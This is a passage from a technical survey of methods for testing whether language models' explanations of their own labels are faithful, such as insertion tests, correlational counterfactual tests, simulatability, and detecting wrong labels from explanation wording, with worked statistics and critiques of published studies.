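Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the *insertion test*, which they call the counterfactual test, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. A model labels a text and explains the label. The experimenter then inserts a word or short phrase into the text and runs the model again. If the label stays the same, the experimenter tries another insertion. If the label changes, the new explanation fails the test unless it contains at least one of the inserted words.

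Suppose an experimenter adds "supposedly" to the invented review from earlier, so that it reads, "The plot is dull, but the acting is supposedly superb and the ending moving." The label changes from Positive to Negative, and the model explains, "The reviewer finds the plot dull." The original review also called the plot dull and was labeled Positive, so the explanation omits the word that changed the label.

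One of the paper's examples comes from e-SNLI, where "neutral" means that the second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the experimenters changed "suit" to "blue suit", it answered "contradiction", which is sensible because the man's suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

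Atanasova and colleagues tested T5-base, a small language model that they trained to imitate human-written explanations. Besides e-SNLI, they used CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with three possible answers, and ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. Some insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and others came from a second T5-base trained to fill gaps in a text to make the text fit a chosen label. Each source supplied four candidates at each of four positions. The table combines both sources and shows, for each dataset, the version of the model with the most failures.

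| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the label | Share of those where an explanation omitted the inserted words | Failures as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column depends heavily on how many insertions the experimenters tried, so it doesn't measure the share of explanations that are unfaithful. If only 3% of insertions changed the label and went unmentioned, and each attempt were independent, sixteen attempts would find at least one failure in 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of texts. Atanasova and colleagues warn that the figures don't estimate overall unfaithfulness, and that trying more positions and candidates could find more failures.

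Explanations omitted random words more often than words chosen by the trained editor in ten of the twelve combinations of model version and dataset. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the random words were rare in these datasets. If so, some omissions may occur because models are less likely to generate rare words, which is a less serious fault than hiding a reason.

An inserted word can also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely more on words that were already there. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that it is rare and that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway. That seems reasonable if an explanation is supposed to name causes, but less clearly so if it is supposed to give the model's reasons, since a word can change a decision without being a reason for it.

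### Explanations that repeat the whole text

A model can pass the insertion test every time by copying the entire input as its explanation, even if it chooses labels at random. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) conclude that an explanation must mention the words that had influence and leave out those that didn't. They also criticize the test for treating influence as all or nothing. A word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the label and so counts as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not count.

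Their repair, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), keeps every insertion, whether or not the label changes. It measures influence as the total shift in the label probabilities:

shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|,

where the sum runs over the labels. In one e-SNLI text, four horses are pulling a carriage, and the second sentence calls the horses scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave "neutral" 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. After the experimenters inserted "joyous" before "horses", the figures were 4.9% and 94.4%. The probability of the third label, "entailment", stayed at 0.1%, so the shift is ½ × (0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70. The new explanation said that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny, so it counts as a mention.

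The score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, counted as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means explanations mention influential insertions more often than others. If mentions are unrelated to influence, the score is zero.

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, giving each model 20 examples with human-written explanations to imitate. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs and kept the 20% of insertions that another model judged most natural. They replaced CoS-E with ECQA, which has longer explanations and five possible answers per question.

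| Dataset | Llama 2 size | Label-changing words omitted, label first | Correlation, label first | Correlation, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| e-SNLI | 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 0.189 |
| e-SNLI | 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 7B | 30.4% | 0.047 | 0.065 |
| ECQA | 13B | 28.6% | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| ECQA | 70B | 24.1% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 7B | 81.3% | 0.040 | 0.125 |
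| ComVE | 13B | 82.0% | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| ComVE | 70B | 70.0% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

Llama 2's explanations do best on ECQA under the original test, where the largest model omits only 24% of the words that changed its label. They do worst on ECQA when scored by the correlation between a word's effect and its mention, because explanations there tend to repeat large parts of the question and so mention most inserted words regardless of effect. On ComVE, the explanations omit most influential words, but they omit the others even more consistently, so a mention is better evidence that a word had an effect.

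The largest model has the highest correlation in every column except the one for ECQA with the explanation first. The 13B model does not clearly improve on the 7B model. Writing the explanation first lowers the correlation on e-SNLI but raises it on ComVE. Even the highest correlation, 0.411, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in influence (0.411²).

### Reducing the test to two yes-or-no facts

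The CCT needs label probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore replaced the shift in probabilities with whether the label changed. Their *phi-CCT* is the correlation between whether the label changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. (Phi is the standard name for a correlation between two yes-or-no variables.) Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the phi-CCT uses all four combinations of influence and mention, whereas the 2023 test uses only the influential words.

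An invented case shows how far apart the two tests can be. Suppose an experimenter inserts 100 words, one at a time:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 12 | 8 |
| Label stayed the same | 40 | 40 |

The explanations mention 12 of the 20 influential words, a rate of 60%. They also mention 40 of the other 80, a rate of 50%. Phi is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of all the row and column totals:

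(12 × 40 − 40 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 52 × 48) = 160 / 1,998 ≈ 0.08.

A reader who sees an inserted word in one of these explanations learns almost nothing about whether it affected the label. The explanations mention 60% of the words that changed the label, but 40 of the 52 words they mention had no effect on it. The correlation between mention and effect is 0.08, which could easily arise by chance with only 100 insertions.

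Dropping the probabilities makes little practical difference. Across the models, datasets and prompts in the 2025 study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%. Cases like the jump from 1% to 49% are evidently uncommon, because most random insertions barely change the probabilities. Counting the mentions of words that had no influence was the important correction to the original test.

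### The effect of length

For the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues ran 75 models on 20,000 insertions from each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Of these models, 34 were base models, which only continue text, and 41 had further training to follow instructions. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and seven were commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team kept only the most natural 5% of insertions, because many in the top 20% still read badly. They asked the instruction-following models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

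Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher on both correlations when it was concise. The short explanations do not necessarily say more about what influenced the label, because phi-CCT also depends on how often insertions change it. The formula in the paper can be rearranged as

phi = (t − f) × √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m)) ),

where t is the mention rate for influential words, f the rate for other words, p the share of insertions that change the label, and m the share that the explanations mention. In the invented case, this gives 0.1 × √(0.16 / 0.2496), again 0.08. When influential words are rare, the formula punishes needless mentions much more than omissions. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's label. The next table applies that share, and an even split, to invented mention rates.

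| Style of explanation | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Phi if 1.4% of insertions change the label | Phi if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Comprehensive | 80% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The same two sets of explanations can rank in either order, depending on how many insertions change the label. That number depends largely on which words are inserted. Phi-CCT scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets, or across models that differ in how easily an insertion changes their label.

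Siegel and colleagues propose another score, *F-AUROC*, which doesn't depend on that share. For each length instruction, they plot the mention rate for influential words (t) against the rate for other words (f). They join the outermost points and measure the area underneath. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if explanations mention every influential word and no others. A single point gives an area of (1 + t − f)/2, so the concise explanations in the table score 0.69 and the comprehensive ones 0.80. A model that can write both kinds scores higher, at about 0.83.

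The example explanations in a prompt affect length too. Human-written explanations are longer than those of instruction-following models on ECQA and shorter on the other two datasets, and models prompted with them adjust their length to match. This is partly why Llama 2's ECQA explanations were wordy. Instruction training let models control how much they mention, but did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning influential words and leaving out the rest.

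### Why larger models score higher

Within each model family, larger models generally scored higher, and every measure of faithfulness rose with task accuracy. F-AUROC was the most closely related to accuracy. These results are much better evidence of an effect of size than the three Llama 2 models could provide.

Larger models don't necessarily have better access to how they reach their labels. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a competent model may solve a problem in the one way that seems natural to people, and may also have learned to write explanations that people find natural. Its explanation would then match how it solved the problem, even if it had no access to that process. In one of their examples, a teacher is telling her class to be quiet in a museum, and the second sentence says that she is trying to have them enjoy the trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed Qwen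 2.5 72B's label from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the word, as most people's would have.

Another of their cases is harder to explain in this way. An older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and Qwen has to classify whether this implies that the man is outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that he might be inside. When the experimenters called the building "greyish", it gave "entailment" 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the man was sweeping in the original text too. No ordinary explanation would mention the colour of the building, so a model that writes ordinary explanations will fail this test whenever its label depends on something odd. Larger models may score higher partly because their labels depend on odd things less often.

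Siegel and colleagues suggest testing this with tasks that have several plausible routes to an answer, and with insertions that affect only some of those routes. If a model only writes the explanations people expect, those explanations would not reliably identify the route it took.

### Explanations that use other words

All these scores depend on finding the inserted word in the explanation. In the review with "supposedly", a model might explain, "The praise for the acting sounds second-hand." That sentence relies on "supposedly" but doesn't repeat it, so the test counts it as an omission. Siegel and colleagues reduce words to their stems so that related forms match, but this doesn't catch synonyms.

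The size of the error depends on which words the model paraphrases. Suppose that, in the invented case with 100 insertions, the explanations paraphrase six of the eight influential words they seem to omit and four of the 40 uninfluential words they seem to omit. If paraphrases count as mentions, the explanations mention 18 of the 20 influential words and 44 of the 80 others, and phi rises from 0.08 to 0.29. This pattern is plausible because a model that uses a word in its reasoning has more chances to reword it. If the model paraphrased both kinds of word equally often, phi would change much less.

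Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases. That is reassuring for T5-base, which had learned to imitate short human explanations, but current chat models write more freely and may paraphrase. In the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge whether an explanation mentioned the word, but stopped after early results suggested that this was not straightforward and might introduce new errors.

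Word matching can also overcount mentions. It matches an inserted word inside a longer one, so "red" would count as mentioned in an explanation that says "covered". It also counts a sentence that calls the inserted word irrelevant. If the word did change the label, that sentence is false, but it is scored the same as one that correctly says the word mattered.

A second test by Atanasova and colleagues turns the explanation into a new input instead of matching words. In one example, the model labelled a pair of sentences "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so its stated reason did not lead to the label it was supposed to justify. This test found failures in 8% to 10% of e-SNLI texts and 23% to 40% of ComVE texts. But it needs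 explanations with a predictable form, so the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI texts and found no way to do it for CoS-E.

Parcalabescu and Frank instead use SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the label and to the words of the explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares the two patterns. If "supposedly" had prompted the phrase "second-hand", it would score high for its contribution to the explanation, even though the word doesn't appear there. The weakness is that an input word can affect an explanation's wording without being part of its meaning.

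### Predicting the model's next answer

A paraphrase is not a problem if the test measures only whether the explanation is informative. *Simulatability* is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The observers were five language models, four of them among the 18 tested. Each observer saw a question and the tested model's answer, and predicted that model's answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it.

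The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Gemma 3 4B, the observers predicted 70.4% of answers correctly without explanations and 81.2% with them. That is 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points of improvement, for a score of 36.5%. This was the highest score, and Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest, 11.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. The growth with size in the insertion tests may therefore level off once a model is reasonably capable, as Mayne and colleagues suggest, although the two kinds of test also measure different things.

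Mayne and colleagues built their inputs from tables rather than ordinary prose. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven tabular datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and turned the rows into sentences with a template. One profile describes a male patient between 40 and 50 with a certain kind of chest pain and normal cholesterol, among other features. It is paired with another real row that differs in at most two of these features. They chose real rows because random insertions are often irrelevant or produce unnatural text, and because changing one thing at a time can miss how features combine. Siegel, who led both studies of the correlational tests, is also an author of this paper.

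The result is therefore little evidence about individual words. A feature such as "no exercise-induced angina" takes up several words, and an explanation can help an observer whatever terms it uses to describe the feature. When two features change together, we can't tell from a correct prediction which one the explanation got right. To test the role of "superb" in a film review, an experimenter would need a related review that differs mainly in that word, and would have to report results for such pairs separately.

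An explanation can also improve predictions without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. When the model gave the same answer to the related question, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer, and with the explanation they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues think the explanation corrects an observer's error. But any firm argument for the original answer might make an observer expect the same answer again, whether or not it named the right features. The two observers that were most accurate without explanations gained about 5 points from them, and the other three gained 11 or 12.

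To test how much of the benefit comes from the model's own account, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The replacements kept roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models, for example, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3 models. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence that models have information about their own decisions that other models lack.

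The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes cases but 6.0% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For the models where Mayne and colleagues report this figure, all five observers predicted the wrong answer in about 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation.

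### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests, including the insertion test, are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. They say these tests assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly unless its reasoning has changed. The sensitivity to commas mentioned earlier contradicts this assumption. They add that artificial inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit. They leave simulatability aside because they consider it derived from faithfulness and plausibility.

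Some of their objections apply more to removal than to insertion. A model that answers from its training may give the same answer after a word is deleted, but an inserted word that changes the answer must have affected the model. Variation between runs is also a smaller problem here. Siegel and colleagues always took the model's most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness. Any remaining random changes should mostly pull the correlation towards zero, so they could make a faithful model look less faithful, but they are a poor explanation for a score of 0.41. In the simulatability study, Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B. The actual score was 35.6%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

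A more serious objection is that the label may be sensitive to trivial edits. If almost any adjective before "building" would have changed Qwen's label, then the meaning of "greyish" had nothing to do with the change. An experimenter could check this by trying several unrelated adjectives in the same place. If only one of them changes the label, its meaning probably matters and the explanation should mention it. If most of them do, the label was unstable, and the explanation should mention that instead.

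Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure only consistency, and their objection applies to any test of outputs. They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not enough, because a model could produce its labels and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. They compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks and found that the tests gave different results for the same models. They don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either. It examines the model more closely than the insertion test, but it still relies on running the model with parts of the input hidden.

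In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues reply that if an inserted word changes the label probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and an explanation can reflect this dependence or fail to. They add that examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better test. Their example is a method that tried to read from a model's internal activity whether it believed its own answer. Later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features. Their reply is convincing when an explanation omits a decisive word, because the explanation has left out a cause, however the model works inside. It is less convincing when the explanation mentions the word, because Parcalabescu and Frank's separate routes remain possible.

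*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function that scores one explanation of one output for one input, for a particular model. Phi-CCT doesn't fit this definition because it is a correlation over a whole collection of insertions, so a model's score of 0.41 doesn't show whether any single explanation is faithful. The 2023 test does assess single explanations, but only explanations of texts that an experimenter has altered. It doesn't test what the model wrote about the original text.

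The control that Mayne and colleagues used would also make the insertion test more informative. Once inserting "joyous" has changed the label to "contradiction", anyone asked to justify that label would probably mention the word, because it is the most obvious evidence in the text. An experimenter could therefore give a different model the altered text and the new label, ask it to explain the label, and calculate phi-CCT from its explanations instead. If the score stayed the same, the first model's explanations would contain nothing about its decision that a reader couldn't have worked out from the text and the label.

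## Can a wrong label be recognised from its explanation?

A wrong label can sometimes be recognised from its explanation. In a study of mathematics lessons, a program that read only the explanations could tell right labels from wrong ones about four times in five. GPT-4's quotations also match human-marked evidence far better when its label is right, but on the two datasets with the largest gaps, much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. An explanation can also show that a label is wrong without showing what caused the error.

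Someone who uses a model to moderate comments may care more about catching its mistakes than about how it made them. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) therefore distinguishes *internal faithfulness*, which is faithfulness in the sense used so far, from *external faithfulness*, which is whether a wrong explanation is a sign of a wrong label.

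In a made-up example, a model removes a comment that uses a swear word to praise a restaurant's barbecue. If the model justifies the removal by calling the word a personal attack, a moderator who reads only that explanation has no reason to object. If the explanation quoted the whole sentence instead, the moderator would see the mistake at once. But if the word alone triggered the removal, the explanation that names it may be more faithful than the one that quotes the sentence.

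### Quotations compared with human-marked evidence

Elbakian and Carton took 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The task in MultiRC is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a short text is true. In SciFact, it is to judge whether a research abstract supports a claim, contradicts it or gives no information about it. HealthFC has a similar task with health claims and medical documents. WikiAttack involves judging whether a comment from a Wikipedia discussion is a personal attack, and Evidence Inference involves judging how two treatments compared in a trial. Given two worked examples per label, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from before 2025, quoted their evidence and then gave a label.

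The table compares GPT-4's quotations with the human marks. In each pair, the first number is for right labels and the second for wrong ones.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 41 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.59 |
| SciFact | 50 | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.11 |
| WikiAttack | 77 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference | 20 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.38 |
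| HealthFC | 55 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.29 |

On SciFact and WikiAttack, GPT-4's F1 drops sharply when the label is wrong, entirely because precision falls, while recall barely changes. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 includes the marked evidence about as often when it is wrong, but with much more text that nobody marked. Gemini's F1 falls almost as far, from 0.80 to 0.14 on SciFact and from 0.82 to 0.16 on WikiAttack.

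On MultiRC, Gemini's quotations are probably worse when its label is wrong, since precision falls from 0.86 to 0.67 and recall from 0.63 to 0.53. Its reported F1 is 0.67 for both right and wrong labels, which would make the quotations useless for spotting errors, but the figure for wrong labels can't be correct. The F1 of a single explanation never exceeds the average of its precision and recall, so the mean F1 over many explanations can't exceed the average of their mean precision and mean recall, which is 0.60 for the wrong labels. Gemini's reported F1 scores on Evidence Inference and HealthFC are also higher than this rule allows.

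The comparison leaves out the explanations that would be easiest to recognise as faulty. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 returned no genuine quotations for 121 of the 300 articles, and the right and wrong labels in the table cover only the other 179. Elbakian and Carton also report that quoting evidence first raised GPT-4's accuracy on this dataset from 81% to 89%. The 89% is 159 out of those 179, so the increase may only mean that GPT-4 does better on articles it can quote.

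### Labels for which there is nothing to mark

SciFact and WikiAttack each have a label for which people marked no evidence. In SciFact, the dataset that *Fact or Fiction* introduced, the marked sentences justify a decision that an abstract supports or refutes a claim, so an abstract that gives no information about the claim has none. In WikiAttack, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment has no highlights by design, as Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*.

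When nobody has marked anything, recall is zero divided by zero, and the scoring software has to assign a value. A common choice is 1, because the model missed nothing. Precision has the same problem when the model quotes nothing. With that convention, the scores for WikiAttack would be:

| Correct label | Model's label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | depends on the quotation | depends on the quotation | depends on the quotation |
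| Not an attack | Not an attack, quotes nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not an attack | Attack, quotes something | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack | Not an attack, quotes nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every wrong label in this table has an F1 of zero, however good the quotation. If GPT-4 mistakes a harmless joke for an attack and quotes exactly the words that misled it, the quotation scores 0 for precision and 1 for recall, even though it would be very useful to a moderator.

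Elbakian and Carton don't say how they scored items without marked evidence, so their use of something like this convention is an inference, but it fits their numbers well. By their count, 72 of GPT-4's 77 wrong WikiAttack labels came with high recall. Carton and colleagues found that people highlighted about 35% of the words in comments that were attacks, so a model that quoted such comments in full would have an average precision of about 0.35. GPT-4's precision was 0.18, so most of the 72 comments must have had few highlighted words or none.

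Another of their results suggests the same thing. GPT-4 classified 92% of WikiAttack comments correctly when it saw only the human-marked evidence, compared with 81% when it also saw the full comment. This is probably because the marked evidence for a harmless comment is an empty text, which reveals the answer.

On MultiRC and Evidence Inference, people marked evidence regardless of the label, so the problem shouldn't arise. When GPT-4 gets the label wrong, its F1 falls by 0.12 and 0.24 on these two datasets, compared with 0.65 and 0.70 on SciFact and WikiAttack. The smaller drops are probably a better guide to how much worse its quotations become, although the one for Evidence Inference is based on only 20 errors.

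### Four kinds of error

To find out why the models chose wrong labels, Elbakian and Carton ran each item again, giving the models the human-marked evidence along with the document. They then sorted the wrong labels by whether the original quotations had high or low recall and whether adding the evidence corrected the label. The counts are for GPT-4.

| Original quotations | With the evidence supplied | Their name for the error | SciFact | HealthFC |
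|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall | right | Retrieval issue | 5 | 40 |
| Low recall | still wrong | Unexplainable | 7 | 4 |
| High recall | right | Confounding evidence | 30 | 7 |
| High recall | still wrong | Misinterpretation | 8 | 4 |

On HealthFC, GPT-4 mostly failed to quote the passages people considered decisive, but gave the right label once it had them. On SciFact, it apparently found the right passages but was misled by other passages. Elbakian and Carton find the SciFact result encouraging because a person or a second prompt can correct a misreading more easily than a missed passage.

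The SciFact counts would mean something different if many of these abstracts gave no information about the claim. Recall would then be high automatically, and supplying the "evidence" would mean telling GPT-4 that there was none, which is close to telling it the label. The term "confounding evidence" would still fit these cases, since GPT-4 treated an irrelevant passage as evidence, but it wouldn't also have recovered the right passage, because none existed. The same doubt applies more strongly to WikiAttack, where 46 of the 77 errors count as misinterpretation, because a model can't misinterpret highlighted words if there are none.

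The HealthFC counts are easier to trust, and they show how well low recall would work as a warning that a label is wrong. GPT-4 returned a genuine quotation for 254 HealthFC items, and its recall was low on 150 of them. Of those 150 labels, 44 (29%) were wrong, compared with 11 (11%) of the other 104. A reviewer who checked only the low-recall labels would catch four in five errors, but would also have to read 106 correct answers. On MultiRC the warning is nearly useless, because the error rate was 17% when recall was low and 13% otherwise.

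### How far human marks can serve as a yardstick

An explanation can have low recall, missing many of the passages humans marked as evidence, even when the label is correct, because the document contains other good evidence. Elbakian and Carton checked this by removing the marked passages and asking for the label again. In 97 of the 150 low-recall HealthFC cases, GPT-4 gave the right label both with and without the marked passages. Many of the passages its explanations left out were therefore not needed to reach the right label.

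Human marks can also be incomplete. Carton and colleagues tested them on six datasets with four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. They turned the usual sufficiency score round so that a high value is good:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(only the marked words)),

where f is again the classifier's probability for its label. A score of 1 means that the marked words alone leave the classifier at least as confident as before.

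In one of their examples, RoBERTa has to decide whether the Puff Daddy album "No Way Out" was released in 1997, and the text says it came out in July of that year. The annotators left out the album's title, so the words they marked don't establish which record came out in 1997, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another example, one sentence has a man sitting on a couch and the other has him lying down. Annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which are plainly the right words, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the classifier hadn't learned that the two words conflict.

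RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but the words people marked were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest on five of the six datasets. A stronger model may use more of the text than people think they need. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

They also found a reason not to take a high sufficiency score at face value. RoBERTa labelled "makes sense . have a good one" as harmless, and the empty set of highlights had a sufficiency of 0.971. The score is high because RoBERTa calls an empty text harmless too. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score so that an empty explanation gets zero:

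normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty text).

After this correction, the marks on harmless comments turned out to be barely more informative than no marks at all.

Low sufficiency does not always mean that the marked words lead to the wrong answer. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was less confident but more accurate when given only the sentences people had marked. In Elbakian and Carton's study, GPT-4's accuracy instead fell from 89% with the full text to 83% with only the marked sentences. So a model that quotes text people didn't mark may have good reasons, and may be right.

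This yardstick is also hard to use for catching errors, because people who have marked the evidence in a text normally know its correct label already. In ordinary use, a reviewer would have to judge each quotation directly, as the moderator does with the barbecue comment. Elbakian and Carton did not test whether people can do this.

### Predicting errors from the wording

A detector that needs no marked evidence would be more useful. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, built one from the wording of the explanations. Four recent models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled about 10,500 things teachers said in school mathematics lessons. Each label was one of six "talk moves", such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasoning, or "None". The models produced 30,300 labels, each with a short explanation.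 Trained mathematics educators had already supplied the correct labels.

The researchers converted each explanation into TF-IDF values and trained five ordinary classifiers to predict whether the label was right. The input included neither the lesson nor the correct label. On 6,110 explanations from lessons outside the training data, the random forest did best, with an F1 of 0.83 and an accuracy of 81%. Logistic regression, the official baseline, scored 0.80 and 79%, so most of the information that helps predict whether a label is right is in individual words.

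A more revealing baseline is a program that always gives the same answer. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 54% of the test explanations belonged to the class that the researchers treated as positive. Always predicting that class would give an F1 of

2 × 0.54 × 1 / (0.54 + 1) ≈ 0.70

and an accuracy of 54%. The improvement from 54% to 81% is substantial, and F1 makes it look smaller than it is.

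The share of errors the random forest catches is less clear. Its recall of 0.854 is described in the abstract as the share of wrong labels it finds, but in the results section as the share of right labels it keeps. Under the abstract's definition, it catches 85% of the wrong labels and falsely flags about 24% of the right ones. Under the other, it catches about 76% and falsely flags 15%. Either way, roughly half of the labels were wrong, which is very high. If only 5% were wrong, only one in five or six of the labels the same detector flagged would be an error.

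Some of the words that distinguish right labels from wrong ones are easy to understand. In explanations for the label Restating, "verbatim", "repeats" and "exactly" were associated with right labels, and "clarify", "rephrase" and "confirm" with wrong ones. Restating means repeating what a student said, while rewording it is a separate move called Revoicing. When a model chooses Restating but writes that the teacher rephrased the answer, it has probably described the lesson correctly and misapplied the definition. A reader who has the definitions could catch this error without seeing the lesson. For Pressing for Reasoning, "justify" and "because" were associated with right labels, and vague words such as "thoughts" and "share" with wrong ones.

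Ahtisham and colleagues also found more tentative words ("might", "could") and more words such as "think" and "realize" in explanations of wrong labels. They take the tentative words to express the models' own uncertainty, but their main example doesn't support this very well. Gemini wrote that a teacher had clarified the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom and doesn't express doubt about the label. The sentence also contains "because", which they count among the signs of a right label.

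The frequency of causal words differs too little between right and wrong labels to help judge a single explanation. Causal words make up 0.18% of the words when the label is right and 0.12% when it is wrong. Since explanations are about twenty words long, that is one causal word in every 28 explanations compared with one in every 42. Length is a slightly better clue. Explanations of wrong labels are longer for most of the six moves, but shorter for Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas.

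The classifier may also succeed partly by detecting which label the model chose. If models are usually right when they answer Pressing for Accuracy and usually wrong when they answer Pressing for Reasoning, any word that reveals the label also predicts whether it is correct. Explanations can reveal a label without naming it. *READER* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that explains its verdicts. A separate program could recover those verdicts from the explanations even after the researchers removed the words "AI" and "HUMAN". For the classroom study, a fair comparison would be a classifier given only the chosen label, the name of the model that chose it and the teacher's words. If it also reached 81%, the explanations would have added nothing to the prediction.

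The researchers came close to this control when they trained a separate random forest for each label, which holds the label constant. F1 was 0.86 for Pressing for Accuracy and 0.78 for Restating, but only 0.48 for Pressing for Reasoning and 0.46 for Getting Students to Relate. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was right, because a program that always answers "right" would score 0.86 if 75% of the labels were right and 0.46 if 30% were.

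Ahtisham and colleagues did not train a detector on some labels and test it on others, or try a subject other than mathematics, so we don't know how well the result carries over. The evidence suggests it may not carry over well. The telltale words are largely specific to each move, and the general classifier scored only 0.15 on Getting Students to Relate. The detector also did worse on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.75, than on GPT-5 and o3, where it exceeded 0.85. It can't catch a missed move, because the models wrote no explanation when they answered "None".

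Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would not show that the explanations it relies on are faithful. The same limit applies to Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool and to the support-contra asymmetry. Ahtisham and colleagues accept this, and treat the explanations as text that happens to contain useful clues. A hedge in an explanation can indicate that the label is wrong without indicating which of the teacher's words misled the model.

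A wrong label can also come with a confident and accurate explanation. For example, a model that has learned to treat every question beginning with "Why" as a request for reasoning may cite that word as its reason for a wrong label. A detector that flags hesitant explanations would miss this one, although it would be the most useful for correcting the model.

### Explanations that conflict with the label or the evidence

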